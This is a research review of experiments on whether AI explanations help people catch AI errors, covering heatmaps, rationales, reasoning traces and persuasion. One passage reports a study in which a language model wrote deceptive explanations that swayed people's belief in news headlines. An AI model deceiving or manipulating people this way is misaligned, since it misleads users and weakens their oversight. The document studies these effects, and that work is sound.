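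In the film review example, the AI gives a plausible reason for a wrong answer. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a person who spots the flaw may then wrongly reject the answer. If they only become suspicious, they have to solve the case from scratch, so the explanation has saved them no work.

A small change to the task can also make an explanation useless for checking the AI's answer. Suppose the question is which of three exits is *nearest*, and the AI draws a route to one of them. The route shows that the exit is reachable but doesn't show whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help. That seems right only if people can trust that each route is the shortest, which they could not easily check.

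As evidence, Fok and Weld classify 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation enabled verification in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They judge that it did not in the other 24. In 21 of these, the person and the AI together did not beat the better of the two. In the remaining three they did, but people did just as well with the AI's answer and a confidence score. These results fit their argument, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known. A fairer test would have people classify the explanations before an experiment and then check whether the classifications predicted its outcome.

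Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. A valid route through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit in some other way. This seems right for mazes, but an explanation can't prove that a loan decision is correct. A loan officer can verify that a nurse applying for a loan has a permanent contract, but can't yet verify that the nurse will repay.

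Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because of the same uncertainty. If two applicants have identical files and the AI recommends approving both, one may repay and the other default. Under the usual definition, the officer was right to follow the AI in the first case and wrong in the second, although no one could have told the two apart. They prefer to ask whether the officer followed the AI when it was *expected* to do better than the officer. This is fairer to the officer, but it requires estimating how accurate the officer and the AI each are on that kind of case. The usual definition is still practical in experiments with known answers, as long as researchers remember that some errors are impossible to catch.

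### When more effort does not settle the answer

Some decisions are hard because the evidence supports more than one answer, unlike a large maze, where anyone who finishes the long search knows the answer. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied such decisions in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and 97 also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it.

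The analysis covered 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of each by how much people disagreed about it when they had no AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is:

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

A biography scores 0 if everyone agrees on the occupation and 1 if answers are spread evenly over the five occupations. Actual scores ranged from 0.10, where about 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where about 47% did.

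On the easy biographies, people who saw highlights followed the AI's wrong answers less often than people who did not. This surprised the researchers, who had expected no effect because they thought people could decide such cases without help, but some people in both groups still followed the wrong answers. As the biographies became harder, both groups followed more wrong answers and the advantage of the highlights shrank. On the hardest, people with highlights followed wrong answers slightly more often than people without them.

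The decline in the benefit of highlights as difficulty increased was statistically significant for agreement with wrong answers (p = 0.039) but not for how often people chose the correct occupation (p = 0.118). Even the first result is probably less certain than its p-value suggests, because the study used only 14 biographies, many with similar difficulty scores. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not for differences between biographies other than difficulty, so a few unusual biographies could have produced much of the trend. The study gives reasonable grounds for thinking that highlights help less on hard cases, but only weak evidence that they do harm there.

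The pattern makes sense if people need their own idea of the answer to judge the AI's reasons. Suppose the AI says "physician" because a biography mentions patients. A reader who has already recognised that the person is a psychologist can dismiss this, since psychologists have patients too, but a reader torn between the two occupations may treat "patients" as the deciding clue. The highlights help that reader see what influenced the AI without making the biography less ambiguous.

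This also explains why explanations can help with hard cases in one experiment but not in the other. The drawn route removed the work that made large mazes hard, but the highlights did not resolve the ambiguity that made the other cases hard. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such explanations for large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation, where a supervisor would recognise the AI's mistakes on seeing them. However, employers usually want help with the difficult cases.

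### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Rationales written by a language model can make checking its answers easier or harder, depending on the problem. Cohen and colleagues ran two between-groups experiments with 20 university students in each group. Everyone worked on ten problems and earned money for each correct answer. In the groups with AI, the AI answered six of the ten correctly.

In the first experiment, people chose the missing panel of a visual pattern from eight options. People working without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups that saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right. One group saw only the answer, and the other three also saw either a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. The four groups did not differ significantly from each other, and the best did about as well as someone who accepted every AI answer.

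People with written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, against 37.5% for people who saw probabilities. The differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). With 20 people in each group, this is too little evidence to conclude either that written explanations hid the errors or that all the formats worked equally well. The researchers also chose the puzzles separately for each group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the answers with written explanations, while a specialised neural network produced those with heatmaps and probabilities. Any difference between the groups could therefore reflect the puzzles or the kinds of mistake each model made.

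The second experiment, with the LSAT questions from the section on measurement, had very different results.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

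The language model's rationales led to significantly higher accuracy than each of the other formats, and the paper reports no other significant difference in accuracy. The group with these rationales was also the only one to beat the AI's own 60%, which requires correcting some of the AI's errors. Even so, most of its 24-point advantage over the group that saw only the answer came from accepting the AI's right answers more often. This added 0.6 × 26.7 = 16 percentage points, while correcting more errors added 0.4 × 20 = 8. The group still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

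It is unclear how certain the improvement in error recovery is. Cohen and colleagues report the same test result for error recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them. They also did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed. The 24-point gain is large enough to take seriously, but the result needs repeating because the groups had only 20 participants each.

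If this result holds up, it is a problem for the verifiability argument. Fok and Weld had classed the LSAT rationales in Bansal and colleagues' experiment as explanations that do *not* enable verification. The expert rationales in the table come from that experiment, and they also produced no significant gain. Yet a language model's rationales for the same kind of question apparently helped people a great deal. One possible reason is that the prompt asked the model to comment briefly on every answer option, so readers could compare the options, much as they could compare routes to all three exits. Fok and Weld could reply that these particular rationales were verifiable after all. But they would then be explaining the result only after seeing it, and a designer would still have to run the experiment to find out which explanation to build.

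Cohen and colleagues suggest that words are better suited to explaining a verbal argument than a visual pattern. Someone who reads "the shapes rotate from left to right" has to translate this back into the picture, just as participants in the maze experiment had to trace the written directions square by square. This is plausible and agrees with the cost-benefit account. But the two experiments also used different models, and ChatGPT-5 wrote the LSAT rationales, so better or more convincing explanations could also have produced the difference.

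### Circuit boards, X-rays and mushrooms

Some of the best evidence that explanations can help comes from people inspecting things they know well. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested heatmaps with workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland and radiologists in the United States. In both experiments, everyone saw the AI's score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

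The 48 factory workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects, next to a picture of a faultless board. Because most boards were good, the researchers used *balanced accuracy*, which averages the accuracy on good boards and the accuracy on defective ones so that both count equally. Balanced accuracy was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with heatmaps, a gain of 7.7 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers with heatmaps found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for the others, and were no slower.

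A preprint by Senoner and colleagues separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | |
| Followed right answers | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Rejected wrong answers | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| **Radiologists** | | |
| Followed right answers | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Rejected wrong answers | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory heatmaps improved both rates, as an explanation should. The check was also unusually easy, because the heatmap pointed to a spot on the board that the worker could compare with the same spot on the faultless board. Almost anyone can see a missing component, and in a repeat of the experiment with untrained online workers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points.

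The second row, however, is based on very few AI errors. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, two defective and three good. The percentages mean that the 22 workers with the score alone accepted 15 wrong answers in total, while the 26 with heatmaps accepted four. The improvement is statistically significant, but a different set of five errors might have been harder to spot.

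The 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3), from 79.1% to 83.8%. The whole gain came from following the AI's right answers more often, and the radiologists rejected fewer of its wrong answers. Here too the AI was wrong on only five images, so the drop in rejections may be chance, but there is no sign that the heatmaps helped radiologists catch errors. They found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, but raised fewer false alarms when they had them.

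This difference fits the verifiability argument fairly well. A heatmap on an X-ray shows the area that most influenced the AI's output, but the radiologist still has to do the difficult part, which is deciding whether the shadow there is a lesion. Explanations improved accuracy in both experiments, but only the factory result is encouraging for a hospital that wants its radiologists to catch the AI's mistakes.

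Experiments on mushroom picking also found benefits, this time for members of the public. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023), 328 visitors to an Austrian art festival went through an artificial indoor forest with a tablet. An app identified the mushrooms they photographed, and the visitors decided which were edible. Those who also saw visual explanations made better decisions, though their trust in the app did not change significantly. *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, an earlier online version with 410 people, also found that people made better decisions with explanations, and that their trust was more appropriate. Teaching participants about AI made no difference.

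A third experiment, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, tested three kinds of explanation on 501 people. Photographs of similar mushrooms improved decisions more than heatmaps or a display of the visual concepts the network had detected. Similar examples suit this task because people can compare the mushroom in front of them with the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues had found the same advantage for pictures of similar meals. People can make better decisions overall without catching more errors, so the mushroom experiments are weaker evidence on this point than the factory experiment. But they show that explanations can help people without professional training, even outside the laboratory.

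### Finding the mistake in a reasoning trace

The way a language model lays out its reasoning affects how easily people find a mistake in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5 reasoning traces for arithmetic, logic or factual questions, in six formats. The researchers planted a single error in some traces, such as a wrong sum or a false assumption, and asked participants to point to the faulty step if they thought there was one.

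| Format | Preferred it overall | Located the planted error | False alarms on correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with almost no reasoning | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Reusable template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

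Most people preferred a plan followed by a solution, but this format was among the worst for finding errors. People located 57.1% of the planted errors in it, compared with 95.5% in plain step-by-step reasoning, and raised more than twice as many false alarms. A plan may make the reasoning look orderly while requiring readers to check the plan, the solution, and whether the two match. Participants also found plain steps the easiest to understand.

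In the format that broke the question into smaller problems, people found 90.5% of the errors but also raised the most false alarms. Asked afterwards which format best supported critical evaluation, more people chose this one than any other. They may have noticed that it made them suspicious without realising how often their suspicions were wrong.

The mismatch between preference and performance is smaller than it first appears, since 13 people (26%) preferred the plan and 11 (22%) preferred plain steps. Each participant judged one trace per format in this part of the study, and only some of those traces contained an error, so several of the percentages are based on roughly 20 judgments. For the factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors in only two of the six formats, so the formats were not all tested in exactly the same way. The gap between 57.1% and 95.5% is probably too large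 to be due to chance alone, but the order of the formats in between could easily change in a larger study.

Unlike most users, participants also knew from the question that a step might be wrong. A loan officer reading a fluent rationale gets no such warning, and a layout that makes mistakes easier to find helps only if the officer decides to look for them.

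## How explanations make people more likely to agree

People can accept a reason without examining it. The best-known demonstration is in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz. Experimenters at a New York university approached people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. When the experimenters had only a few pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request with no reason, and 94% agreed if the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who wants to use a photocopier.

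When the experimenters had more pages to copy, 24% of people agreed whether they heard the empty reason or no reason at all, while 42% agreed when the experimenter said they were in a rush. People apparently considered the reason once the favour was a bigger inconvenience. For a loan officer, agreeing with the AI is usually more like the small favour, because it takes one click and nobody will learn for years whether the decision was wrong.

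The result is less certain than its fame suggests. Each small-request group had only about 15 people, so the difference between 60% and 93% is about five people. In a partial replication from 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people at a photocopier were less willing to help someone whose reason was controllable, such as not wanting to wait, than someone whose reason was outside their control. This suggests that people did pay attention to the content of the reason. Langer and colleagues disputed this interpretation. Writers have described the original study far more often than researchers have repeated it.

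Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype app that gave nutrition recommendations with a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. But with roughly ten people per group, the study could have missed a large difference, and it measured trust rather than reliance. Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews is better evidence because the random heatmap changed what people did, improving their accuracy by most of the amount that the real heatmap did.

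### Why a reason convinces before anyone checks it

It often makes sense to treat a reason as a sign of competence when it comes from another person. Suppose a colleague is right 70% of the time, and can give a convincing reason for 90% of their right answers but only 45% of their wrong ones. Hearing a convincing reason should then make us more confident, even if we can't judge its content. By Bayes' rule:

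odds of being right after hearing the reason = odds before × P(reason | right) / P(reason | wrong)

With the colleague, the last fraction is 2, so the odds go from 7:3 to 14:3, and the probability of a right answer rises from 70% to about 82%. A language model can write a convincing paragraph for almost any answer. If it does so for 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, the fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 70%. An officer who responds to the model as they would to the colleague will be about 12 points too confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. (These figures are invented.)

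Well-written prose may add to this, because people tend to believe what they find easy to take in. In 1999, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily readable statements to be true slightly more often, although the colour had no bearing on their truth. The wording of a rationale is more informative than colour, since a confused argument can be a sign of a confused adviser, but a language model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones.

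An argument can even make it harder for people to tell a right answer from a wrong one when they would otherwise do so easily. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for the right answer and for a wrong answer to each of 100 common-sense questions. Online participants then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

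| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions about social situations** | | | |
| No argument | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| Argument in favour | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| **Questions about general knowledge** | | | |
| No argument | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| Argument in favour | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |

The arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible and right answers less plausible, shrinking the gap between their ratings by more than 40%. Palta and colleagues suggest that when people read an argument that something obvious is "plausible", they may take it to mean that it is only plausible. If so, the drop for right answers might not occur with an AI that states its answer flatly and then defends it. The comparison was also not fully randomised, because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants. The rise for wrong answers is more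 relevant here, because a paragraph of text made them look better even on questions where ordinary people are experts.

Palta's arguments for wrong answers resemble what a dishonest adviser would write. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models...* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested dishonest explanations directly in a preregistered experiment. People judged whether news headlines were true, then saw an AI's verdict with or without an explanation. Deceptive explanations strengthened belief in false headlines and weakened belief in true ones more than a wrong verdict alone did. They also changed people's minds more than honest explanations did.

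That last comparison may partly reflect what people already believed. Someone who already believes a true headline can't become much more confident when an honest explanation supports it, but can become much less confident when a deceptive one disputes it. A deceiver can also choose whatever claims are most convincing, whereas an honest explanation has to keep to the facts. The comparison with a wrong verdict given without an explanation avoids both problems, and it is the relevant one for a bank. The bank's model isn't designed to deceive, but when its answer is wrong, a language model's explanation of that answer still supports a false conclusion, and readers can't tell from the text whether it was meant to deceive them.

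Danry and colleagues found, however, that people considered explanations less credible, and were misled by them less, when the reasons did not logically support the conclusion. So people do respond to an explanation's content when the argument itself is flawed. An explanation that is logically sound but factually wrong is harder to guard against, because readers cannot detect the error from the explanation alone.

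### Persuasive writing and wrong predictions

Marusich and colleagues used income and exam predictions to test how the persuasiveness of explanations affects decisions. They preregistered the hypotheses that more persuasive explanations would make people follow GPT-4o more often and decide less accurately. Each of the 320 participants judged 20 cases, and the explanations appeared word by word to discourage skimming.

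Neither hypothesis held. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction (p = 0.03). Mildly persuasive explanations seemed to have the same effect, though the evidence was weaker (p < 0.09). Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, and the rate appeared to fall back. They contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off, and people also took much longer to respond to them.

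Accuracy did not change measurably, even though the AI was right about 70% of the time and people followed it more often. If they had followed both right and wrong predictions five points more often, accuracy would have risen by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which is too little to detect reliably with 80 people per group. An exploratory analysis suggests that the actual gain was even smaller, because much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions, in some cases more than on right ones. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and those who also saw explanations seemed worse at it.

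Another exploratory comparison points the same way, though neither is conclusive. About 30% of people were more accurate than the AI when they saw no explanation, and 31% were when they saw neutral explanations. Only 23% were with the two persuasive kinds, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, found a larger effect for both correct and incorrect answers. In a preregistered experiment with 308 participants, people relied more on a language model's answer when it came with an explanation. The researchers chose which features of the responses to test from an earlier study. In it, they watched people think aloud while using a language model to answer factual questions, and noted which features made them believe or doubt it.

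But people relied less on incorrect answers when the response came with sources, which gave them something outside the text to check, or when its explanation was inconsistent. For example, a rationale might describe the nurse's debts as "modest for this income" in the first sentence and "too high" in the last. The effect of inconsistencies, like that of Danry's illogical arguments, shows that at least some participants were reading with care. However, contradictions help people only if wrong answers contain more of them than right answers do, and a better model will produce fewer of them even when its conclusion is wrong. Improving the writing could therefore remove one of the few signs by which people recognise an error.

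### Good ideas turned down

Language-model rationales have also affected people making real decisions about proposals. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which supports ventures with a social purpose. In 3,002 decisions, 228 evaluators judged which of 48 submissions to a global health challenge should advance to the next round. They decided without AI help, with a GPT-4 recommendation to pass or reject the submission, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

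According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, which summarises the newest version of the paper, evaluators who decided without seeing GPT-4's recommendations happened to agree with it in 54% of decisions. With the recommendations, agreement rose to roughly 75%, whether or not a rationale was included. The recommendations alone therefore accounted for nearly all of the increase.

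*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that evaluators who saw rationales alongside recommendations became especially likely to follow recommendations to reject. As a result, they turned down substantially more ideas that an independent expert panel would have let through. They also made fewer "productive overrides", in which someone correctly goes against a flawed recommendation. Only the recommendations without rationales brought people's decisions closer to the panel's.

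Two groups can agree with an AI about equally often while one of them makes worse mistakes. Rejections may be easier to argue for than approvals. Okoone reports that the researchers point to two reasons: negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good, and that rejecting an idea doesn't commit anyone to spending anything. A language model can find something wrong with nearly any early-stage proposal, which gives an unsure evaluator a justification for rejecting it.

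An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, found that evaluators with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission than those without. When GPT-4 based a rejection on objective criteria, which concern facts, adding a rationale made no significant difference to whether people followed it. When it used subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgment, people followed it 12 points more often if they also saw a rationale. This was true of both the 72 experts and the 156 other evaluators. It fits the argument about verifiability fairly well, since an evaluator can look up whether a submission includes a working prototype but not whether its idea is original enough.

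The researchers also recorded mouse clicks. Evaluators who clicked more on a recommendation to reject on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly if it came with a rationale. Close reading may have protected them from being persuaded, but the doubt may also have come first, since someone who already doubts a recommendation will probably click around to look into it.

The versions differ on how much harm the rationales did. In their conference abstract, Lane and colleagues wrote that evaluators did better with either kind of AI help than alone, and only that rationales *may* lead people to reject more unconventional ideas of high potential. In every version that compares decision quality, rationales brought no improvement over the recommendation alone. The size of the loss is less certain, especially because there were only 48 submissions and GPT-4 disagreed with the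 panel on only some of them. The study counted an idea as good if four experts wanted to see it again, and no one knows which ideas would have succeeded.

### Leaving the decision to the AI

A loan officer remains officially responsible for a decision whatever appears on the screen. But MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* argues that AI can alter people's sense of responsibility, which makes them think through the consequences of what they do. An explanation might weaken this sense by making it seem that the AI has already done the thinking. If the file already contains three paragraphs of reasons for declining the nurse, the officer may feel there is little left to add.

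In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect with 200 people. Participants judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half of them also saw a feature attribution. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its input data to make it wrong on half of the cars. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

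The researchers were mainly interested in how often people abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Their statistical model separates several routes from explanations to this mistake. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and more responsible, and both beliefs were associated with more mistakes. When the model held those two beliefs constant, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer mistakes. In standardised units, the harmful routes add up to 0.43 and the helpful one to −0.26, for a net effect of 0.17.

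This would explain why explanations so often fail to help. People understand more and so resist some bad advice, but they also relax, and the second effect is larger. However, the evidence for this account is weaker than the model makes it seem, because the researchers randomised only the explanations. The other links are correlations among participants' questionnaire responses and behaviour. Participants filled in the questionnaire after giving their answers about the cars, so those who had just changed several answers to match the AI may have concluded that it was competent, or preferred to think that it was responsible for the outcome. Trust and transparency ratings were also closely correlated (0.77), which makes their effects hard to separate. Without any adjustment, people who found the AI transparent made slightly more mistakes than others.

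In the randomised comparison, seeing explanations correlated only weakly (0.105) with abandoning right answers. That is about 0.3 more such mistakes per person over twelve cars, a difference that chance could easily produce with 200 people. Explanations correlated about as weakly with trust and with responsibility. The experiment therefore gives a plausible account of how an explanation could make people hand over a decision, but it doesn't establish that these explanations did so.

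It would also help to assign responsibility at random, for example by telling some participants they will have to justify their decisions to a supervisor. If explanations mislead people by making them feel less responsible, explanations should mislead this group less.

### Explanations that do not persuade

Some explanations don't make people more likely to agree with an AI, even when people like them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes tests of an AI that recommends changes to hospital rotas. Users welcomed its explanations, and those who found the AI better explained tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.71). Yet the explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted its recommendations. Marusich and colleagues cite a similar result by Martens and others, who turned feature attributions into short stories. Around nine in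 ten general users found the stories more convincing than the original explanations, and they understood the model better, but they agreed with it no more often.

A null result from a small study of experts is weak evidence, but these cases suggest that explanations do not always persuade. People who plan rotas for a living already have firm views about what makes a good one. Likewise, a loan officer who knows why a job change is harmless for a nurse may find the rationale for rejecting the loan well written and still approve it. People who are unsure are probably the most open to persuasion, and they would also benefit most from a reliable way to tell good advice from bad.

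### Is persuasion useful when the AI is usually right?

Making people more willing to agree is arguably harmless, or even desirable, if the AI is accurate. People often reject right answers, and explanations that persuade them would then prevent more mistakes than they cause. Similarly, doctors persuade patients to take effective medicines, and few people object that the patients have not checked the trials.

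Making people more likely to agree with an AI can improve the accuracy of their decisions if the AI is right often enough. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports what looks like a favourable case. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no significant change in how often they overrode wrong advice. Taking both changes at face value, including the non-significant one, the explanations would improve accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about a third of the time. Whether more agreement helps also depends on which kind of mistake is worse. According to Okoone, Lane's team suggest that persuasive rationales could be useful in fraud detection or quality control, where an organisation may want people to err on the side of caution.

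The argument is weaker when the person being persuaded is supposed to catch the AI's errors. The invented figures below compare an explanation that mainly persuades the officers with one that helps them recognise mistakes.

| | Follow right answers | Follow wrong answers | Accuracy if AI is 90% right | Accuracy if AI is 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 40% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
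| Persuasive explanation | 97% | 90% | 88.3% | 70.9% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 97% | 40% | 93.3% | 85.9% |
| Accept every answer | 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 70.0% |

With the better AI, the persuasive explanation raises accuracy by almost six points, so the objection is right that it helps. But the officers still do worse than if they had always followed the AI. The more an explanation succeeds by persuasion alone, the closer the result comes to that of the AI working without the officers, and a bank that wants this result doesn't need to employ them. If it employs them because they know things that the model doesn't, such as the terms of the nurse's new contract, it needs them to use that knowledge. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) calls this *unique human knowledge* and argues that a person and an AI do best together only if the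 person overrides the AI where the two conflict.

A model that is usually right can also be much less accurate in some cases, where a fluent explanation sounds just as convincing. The bank's model might be right 90% of the time for salaried applicants but only 70% for people who have recently changed jobs. The same persuasive explanation would then improve officers' accuracy with the first group and reduce it by more than six percentage points with the second. The model's accuracy could also fall over time as the economy changes. Officers who frequently disagree with the model might notice this, but those it has persuaded will give the bank fewer warnings of the decline.

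If officers reject good advice because they underestimate the model, the bank can tell them how often the model has been right on similar applications. This accurate information could raise agreement, and by different amounts for the two groups. A rationale that is equally convincing for every answer gives officers no reason to be more careful with the second group than with the first.

Even the arithmetic requires someone to count the errors. If a persuasive rationale leads an officer to approve a bad loan, the bank eventually finds out, but if it leads the officer to decline the nurse, who would have repaid, there is no default to record and the decision looks prudent. In Lane's experiment, wrongly rejected ideas could be counted only because a panel had judged the same submissions. Without such a check, an organisation could see its staff agreeing with the AI more often and fewer of their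 approvals going wrong, and reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the explanations are working.

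## How explanations change what people notice, believe and learn

An explanation can also affect decisions on which the AI gives no advice. Suppose a loan officer reads hundreds of feature attributions, and in many of them a short time in the current job adds several points to the estimated risk. The officer may come to see any recent job change as a warning sign, even when the system is down. Each attribution described one model's estimate for one applicant, but the officer has drawn a conclusion about borrowers in general. The officer's decisions will improve if that conclusion is true. If it is false, or true of most borrowers but not of nurses, the officer will make mistakes that no measure of reliance can detect, because there is no AI answer to follow or reject.

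Psychologists call a person's internal picture of how something works a *mental model*. A loan officer's mental model of borrowers includes which facts matter, whether each one makes repayment more or less likely, and by how much.

### Counting the same fact twice

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two studies. In the first, 607 members of the public played a lending game. In each round, a participant could keep ten units of money or lend them to a borrower. Participants who lent the money ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and none otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether to repay. Participants saw ten facts about each borrower, such as how competitive, patient and agreeable they were and whether they had older siblings.

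Participants judged ten borrowers without AI, then 20 new ones with an AI's predictions, then the first ten again without it. One group saw only the predictions, and the other also saw a feature attribution with coloured bars. Nobody learned during the game which borrowers had repaid.

Bauer and colleagues used participants' choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each trait. The attributions moved these weights towards the model's. Participants gave far more weight than before to competitiveness and patience, which the bars marked as most important. They gave 45% less weight to agreeableness, which they had relied on most and the model almost ignored. People who saw attributions also gave 27% less weight to the prediction itself, and their decisions got worse.

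| Correct decisions | Before the AI | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and attribution | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Most of the harm was in decisions about very competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, people who saw attributions still refused to invest in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction. Accuracy in these cases was 53.5% with attributions and 78.9% without them.

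They seem to have counted the same fact twice. The AI had already taken the borrower's competitiveness into account and still predicted repayment. A loan officer would make the same mistake by seeing a risk of 18%, which is under the bank's cut-off, and declining the loan because six of those points come from a recent job change. Each bar looks like separate evidence, but the total already includes it.

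The attributions made people reject good advice, whereas many other experiments found overreliance. The type of error may depend on whether the explanation gives people an argument for the AI's answer or a list of factors that they can reweigh for themselves.

People may also misread the weights an explanation assigns to words. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), irrelevant features such as a word's length affected how influential people thought the word was, even though the explanation explicitly showed the word's influence.

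### Beliefs that outlast the AI

In the last stage of the lending game, people who had seen only predictions weighed the traits much as they had at the start. Those who had seen attributions still gave 149% more weight to competitiveness and 59% more to patience, and they were about four points less accurate than before they encountered the AI. Participants had been too reluctant to lend to very competitive borrowers from the start, and the attributions strengthened this mistaken belief.

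People gave agreeableness less weight while they could see the bars, then returned to their original view. They kept only the lessons that agreed with what they already thought. This looks like *confirmation bias*, the tendency to accept information that supports one's beliefs more readily than information that contradicts them.

One trait in one game is weak evidence of such a bias, so Bauer and colleagues tested for it directly with 153 German property professionals. The professionals used sliders to estimate how many euros per square metre each of three features added to or subtracted from a flat's price: its city (Frankfurt or Cologne), a balcony, and the district's share of Green voters. They then priced eight flats with no help, with an AI's price, or with the AI's price and an attribution. Afterwards, they set the sliders again without help.

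The experts' beliefs about each feature changed by an average of €166 with no help, €165 with the AI's prices alone and €299 with attributions. They therefore learned nothing measurable from the prices alone about what makes a flat expensive. A bank that wants its officers to learn from patterns a model has found probably has to show them more than the model's predictions.

Bauer and colleagues describe the learning as a weighted average:

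new belief = *w* × old belief + (1 − *w*) × attribution

If an expert thinks a balcony adds €200, the attribution puts it at €600 and *w* is 0.75, the new belief is €300. An unbiased learner would use the same *w* whether or not the attribution agreed with the old belief. To test whether the experts did this, the researchers ran a regression that estimated the two weights separately, and compared attributions that pointed in the same direction as the expert's belief with those that pointed the other way.

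| Weight given to the attribution | When it conflicted | When it agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Beliefs held with low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Beliefs held with high confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The difference was significant overall and for confident beliefs, but not for beliefs held with low confidence. Some of this may be sensible, since someone who has sold flats for 20 years has reason to doubt a model that predicts lower prices for flats with balconies. It is hard to distinguish such doubt from a reluctance to be wrong. In either case, explanations have the least influence on confident but mistaken beliefs, the ones that most need correcting.

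The professionals also applied what they had learned to a market where it may not have been true. Their last task was to price a flat without help in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. Those who had seen attributions gave an average of €3,140 per square metre if the district had few Green voters and €6,092 if it had many. This gap of almost €3,000 was more than twice what the attributions had implied for Frankfurt and Cologne (about €1,265). Among professionals who had priced the earlier flats without help, the gap was only about €480.

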